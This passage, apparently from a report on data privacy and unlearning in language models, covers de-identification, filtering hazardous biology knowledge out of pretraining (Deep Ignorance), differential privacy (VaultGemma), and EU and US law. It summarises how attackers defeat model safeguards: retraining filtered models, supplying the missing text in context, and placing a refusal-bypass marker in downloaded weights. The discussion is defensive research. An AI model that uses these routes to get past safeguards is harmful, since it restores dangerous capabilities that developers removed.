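For a note with 20 identifiers, the chance of missing at least one is 14% at the lower miss rate and 41% at the higher one. Real misses tend to cluster, for instance around unusual names, so fewer notes may leak, but some people are much more exposed than others. Web pages are more varied than hospital notes, so a program tuned on hospital notes would probably miss more identifiers in web pages.

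One remedy is to replace the names the program finds with realistic invented ones. If the program misses a real name, a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones. This doesn't work well if the program misses the same name in many documents, because the real name repeats while the invented ones vary.

To remove the customer's name everywhere, a developer would have to know to look for it. The EDPB suggests an opt-out list, on which people identify themselves so that developers can exclude their data. Such a list could help the customer, but the developer would have to protect it, because it would name people who have information they want to keep private.

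### Leaving out a whole subject

Hazardous knowledge is easier to filter in one way, because documents about it share a vocabulary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models with little knowledge of subjects relevant to biological weapons. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 biology papers, then used a simple program to search the training data for those terms. Over 90% of the documents contained too few of them to need further review. A small classifier could select which of the rest to remove, for less than 1% of the computation that training used.

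O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of the pre-training data. They tested the models with questions about harmless facts that somebody working on a biological weapon would also need. Many multiple-choice questions on the subject are easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. When the models had to judge each answer separately, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

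The filtered models were also difficult to retrain on the subject. After 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, they still had less knowledge of it than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to make one of those safeguards ineffective, but it did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. Filtering gave much stronger protection than most unlearning methods have, probably because the models had little hidden knowledge to recover.

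However, the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when somebody supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the right summary. A safeguard added after training prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Filtering may therefore offer little protection if the model has a search tool and the information is on the web.

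Later work tries to make filtering less wasteful. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), as its title suggests, filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. It also reports that a developer could train the missing content back in for legitimate users with fairly few resources, while an attacker would need a lot. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the hazardous knowledge and training the model to use it only after a special marker at the start of its reply. The provider's software writes the marker, and a user who pastes it into a question gets a refusal. This can work for a model behind a chat interface, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can put the marker wherever they like.

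Filtering out a subject works best when the developer can do without the whole subject, so it doesn't suit the customer's medical record very well. The documents that reveal the diagnosis may have nothing in common except the customer's name, and removing every document about the disease would leave a gap in the model's medical knowledge.

### Keeping records outside the weights

A model that has learned a hospital's records cannot reliably share one patient's record with that patient's doctor and withhold it from everyone else, because the weights are the same for every user. A database, by contrast, can have different permissions for every row.

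The hospital can therefore leave the records in a database and train the model without them. When a doctor asks about a patient, a program outside the model checks whether the doctor is treating that patient, fetches only the record the doctor may read, and adds it to the context. The program has to check before it fetches anything, because a model given all the records and instructed to mention only the permitted ones might reveal the others in response to a clever question.

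O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for hazardous biology. A provider could filter the subject out of the weights and keep it in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users. This would rely on the filtered models' ability to use information in their context, which is a weakness when an attacker supplies the information.

Keeping records in a database also makes them easier to delete. Once the hospital deletes a patient's row, the model can't retrieve it in later conversations. But each answer that uses a record still puts it into a context, which creates more copies. The permissions must also cover anything derived from the records, such as the passages in a vector store. Otherwise, a receptionist who can't open a patient's file might still get a summary of it.

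### Limiting what one record can change

Sometimes the records themselves have to be in the training data, for example because a hospital wants a model that writes notes the way its doctors do. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the result. A training procedure $A$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and for any set of models $T$,

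$$P\big(A(D)\in T\big)\le e^{\epsilon}\,P\big(A(D')\in T\big)+\delta$$

The formula resembles the definition of certified removal, but it applies before anyone asks for a deletion. The model is already close to one that never used the example. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee, and δ allows a tiny probability that the guarantee fails.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with one billion weights, trained from scratch with ε at most 2 and δ about 0.0000000001. Suppose the customer's nine-digit insurance number, chosen at random, appears once in the training data, and a thief has one guess. Including the number in the data raises the thief's chance of guessing it from one in a billion to at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, in a billion, plus δ.

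The guarantee is weaker for a fact with few possible values. If the thief thinks there is a 10% chance the customer has psoriasis, evidence from the model could raise that to at most about 45%, leaving δ aside. These are worst-case limits, and real attackers would usually learn less.

The promise also covers only one training sequence of 1,024 tokens. VaultGemma's developers treat repeated sequences as separate, and their data could include the same document up to seven times. If the insurance number appears in $k$ sequences, ε becomes $k$ times as large. The thief's chance is then at most about 0.12% for seven copies and 49% for ten. For eleven, the formula gives no useful limit. A hospital would therefore want to apply the definition to all of a patient's records together, so it would need to know which records belong to whom.

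Differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from inferring the diagnosis from other information, such as a list of the customer's prescriptions.

### How the training works and what it costs

To train a model this way, the developer changes the ordinary training step:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\eta}{b}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b}\text{clip}_C\big(\nabla L(w_t;x_i)\big)+\text{noise}\right)$$

Clipping limits the size of each example's contribution to at most $C$, so no single example can change the weights much. The program then adds random noise. For VaultGemma, the noise on each weight had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times $C$, so it could largely mask a single sequence's contribution. The model can still learn a pattern that thousands of sequences share because their contributions add up, which is why VaultGemma's training used about 518,000 sequences at each step.

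The developers ran the standard extraction test on about a million passages of VaultGemma's training data and found no memorised text, even when they counted near matches. All the ordinary Gemma models they compared it with had memorised some.

But VaultGemma was much less capable than ordinary models of its time. The table compares its scores with those of Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

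| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing the likely continuation of a passage | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Some of the gap comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe. But the largest relative loss is in trivia, which makes sense because an obscure fact, like a secret, may appear in only a few documents, and the clipping and noise affect both in the same way.

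Developers can also use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports what this cost two small models:

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | ε = 8 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, sorting news by topic | 90.1% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 79.5% | 48.3% | 46.2% |
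| VaultGemma 1B, sorting news by topic | 90.7% | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| VaultGemma 1B, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 59.9% | 37.7% | 36.3% |

The second task has three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33% accuracy. Almost all of the accuracy loss occurs between ordinary training and ε = 8, and strengthening the privacy guarantee from ε = 8 to ε = 3 lowers accuracy by only another one or two points. A company that accepts the first loss therefore has little reason to choose the weaker guarantee. Larger models might lose less accuracy, but these results can't show that.

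Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. The VaultGemma team warns that this fine-tuning does not erase what the model memorised in pre-training, and that calling such a model private can give people a false sense of security.

### What people can demand by law

In the EU, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased. This right applies, for example, if a company no longer needs the data, if it relied on consent that the person has withdrawn, or if it used the data unlawfully. Exceptions include freedom of expression and legal claims. A company normally has a month to respond.

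The customer can clearly use this right against a company that keeps the chat in a log. It is less clear whether the right covers a trained model, because regulators disagree about whether a model contains personal data.

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a trained language model holds no personal data. The commissioner reasoned that the model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). People can still request deletion of an AI system's inputs and outputs, as Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation* explains. Denmark's regulator shares Hamburg's view of the model itself. Under this view, a developer's illegal training would not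 make it illegal for others to use the model, according to the law firm MoFo's *Do LLMs store personal data?* (2024).

The EDPB took a different position in its December 2024 *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, saying that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting anyone's personal data out of it is insignificant, both through questions and through direct attacks on the weights. Regulators should consider every method that somebody is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download may therefore need much stronger evidence of anonymity than one that only a company's employees can access.

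The evidence on memorisation supports the EDPB's position. A model's weights can hold information about the customer without containing a readable sentence about them, just as a compressed file holds text that cannot be read until a program opens it. In July 2025 Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), also said that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim. However, with case-by-case decisions, nobody can be sure of the answer in advance. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* counted 161 uses of "may" or "might" in the opinion. A model's legal status could also change without any change to its weights if somebody publishes a better attack.

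The EDPB says that if a developer used personal data unlawfully, regulators can fine it or order it to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, as long as this is proportionate. They should consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, and whether the order is technically and financially feasible. Retraining the model might be enough to avoid erasing it.

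In its July 2026 draft on scraping, the EDPB accepts that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. If a model reveals someone's health data, the EDPB wants the developer to block such answers immediately, for instance with an output filter. It treats unlearning as a possible alternative if the methods become good enough to guarantee deletion. The draft may change, since the public could comment on it until 30 October. EU institutions were also negotiating reforms that could change core concepts of the GDPR, according to Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* (2026).

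### Orders to destroy models

The United States has no general law like Article 17, but its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies destroy models as part of settlements. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, a photo app company that had promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts, but had kept them. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. In 2022, the FTC required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. A 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid covered face recognition in shops.

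Destroying a model avoids the question of whether unlearning works, and it takes away the benefit of collecting the data. But none of these three cases involved a large language model. An order to destroy a model that hundreds of millions of people use would be much harder to justify over one medical record, and it would not remove copies others had downloaded.

### Are memorised songs copies?

A German court has considered the same question about models under copyright law. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in answer to simple questions. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that the models contained the lyrics and that this was itself unlawful copying. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the lyrics in the answers. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment and could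 still appeal it.

In July 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, a company whose AI generates music, in a case about six songs. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno has to pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which also stores a work imperfectly, and held that a model contains a song if somebody can get the song back out. A British court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image model in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

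These rulings weaken the argument that a model can't contain something because its weights store it in a different form. But they don't decide whether the GDPR applies to a model, and they would not help the customer directly, because nobody owns the copyright in a diagnosis. They also concern famous songs, which models memorise far more readily than a record that appeared once in the training data.

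### Is it worth removing only some of the copies?

A company that assumes leaked information is permanent might decide not to try to erase it. The law could even encourage this, since regulators consider whether an order is feasible, and a company might hope for leniency because it has built a system from which it can't delete anything. That would be risky in the EU, where a regulator can consider ordering the deletion of the whole model if partial deletion is impossible.

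There is also a practical reason to erase what one can, and it applies more to a diagnosis than to a key. One thief is enough to misuse a key. Suppose ten copies of it remain, and each has a 20% chance of reaching a thief this year. The chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.8^{10}=89\%$$

If the company deletes five copies, the chance is still 67%. Revoking the key would have been far more useful. With a diagnosis, each additional reader can add to the harm. A stranger in another country may not care, but an employer, an insurer or a neighbour might. If each copy reaches about the same number of different people, deleting half the copies roughly halves the number of readers.

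Copies aren't equally easy to find, so a company can often do better than that. Suppose one copy appears when anybody searches for the customer's name, and 500 people read it each year, while nine others are in obscure datasets with one reader each. Removing the first copy reduces the number of yearly readers from 509 to 9, although 90% of the copies remain.

EU law has recognised the value of making personal information harder to find since 2014, when a Spanish man, Mario Costeja González, won a case against Google. He wanted old newspaper notices about his debts to stop appearing in searches for his name. The EU's highest court ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove such links, even if the newspaper's pages stay online. A landlord who searches for the person's name probably won't find the pages, although somebody who knows where to look still can.

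An output filter can do something similar for a model. The weights may still hold the information, but the chatbot no longer gives it to a curious colleague. The EDPB also suggests giving people a way to report that a model reveals their data and to show how, so the developer can reproduce the problem and try to fix it. The company should not describe a filter as deletion, because the customer may need to know that the risk remains.

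Trying to remove information can also expose it. Costeja González's court victory against Google made his debts known around the world, and people who compare two versions of a model or a file can discover what somebody wanted to hide. A request to delete a record may also create another copy, if the customer has to send the record to a company that didn't know it had one. It is safer to remove copies quietly, starting with the ones people are most likely to see.

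In the example, the company can still delete the script from its own systems, ask the AI provider to delete the chat, and check whether the chat could have entered any training data. If the GDPR applies, the company must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and tell the customer directly if the risk is high. The customer can't change the diagnosis, but can watch for fraud, ask others to delete what they hold, and perhaps tell an employer or a relative before somebody else does.
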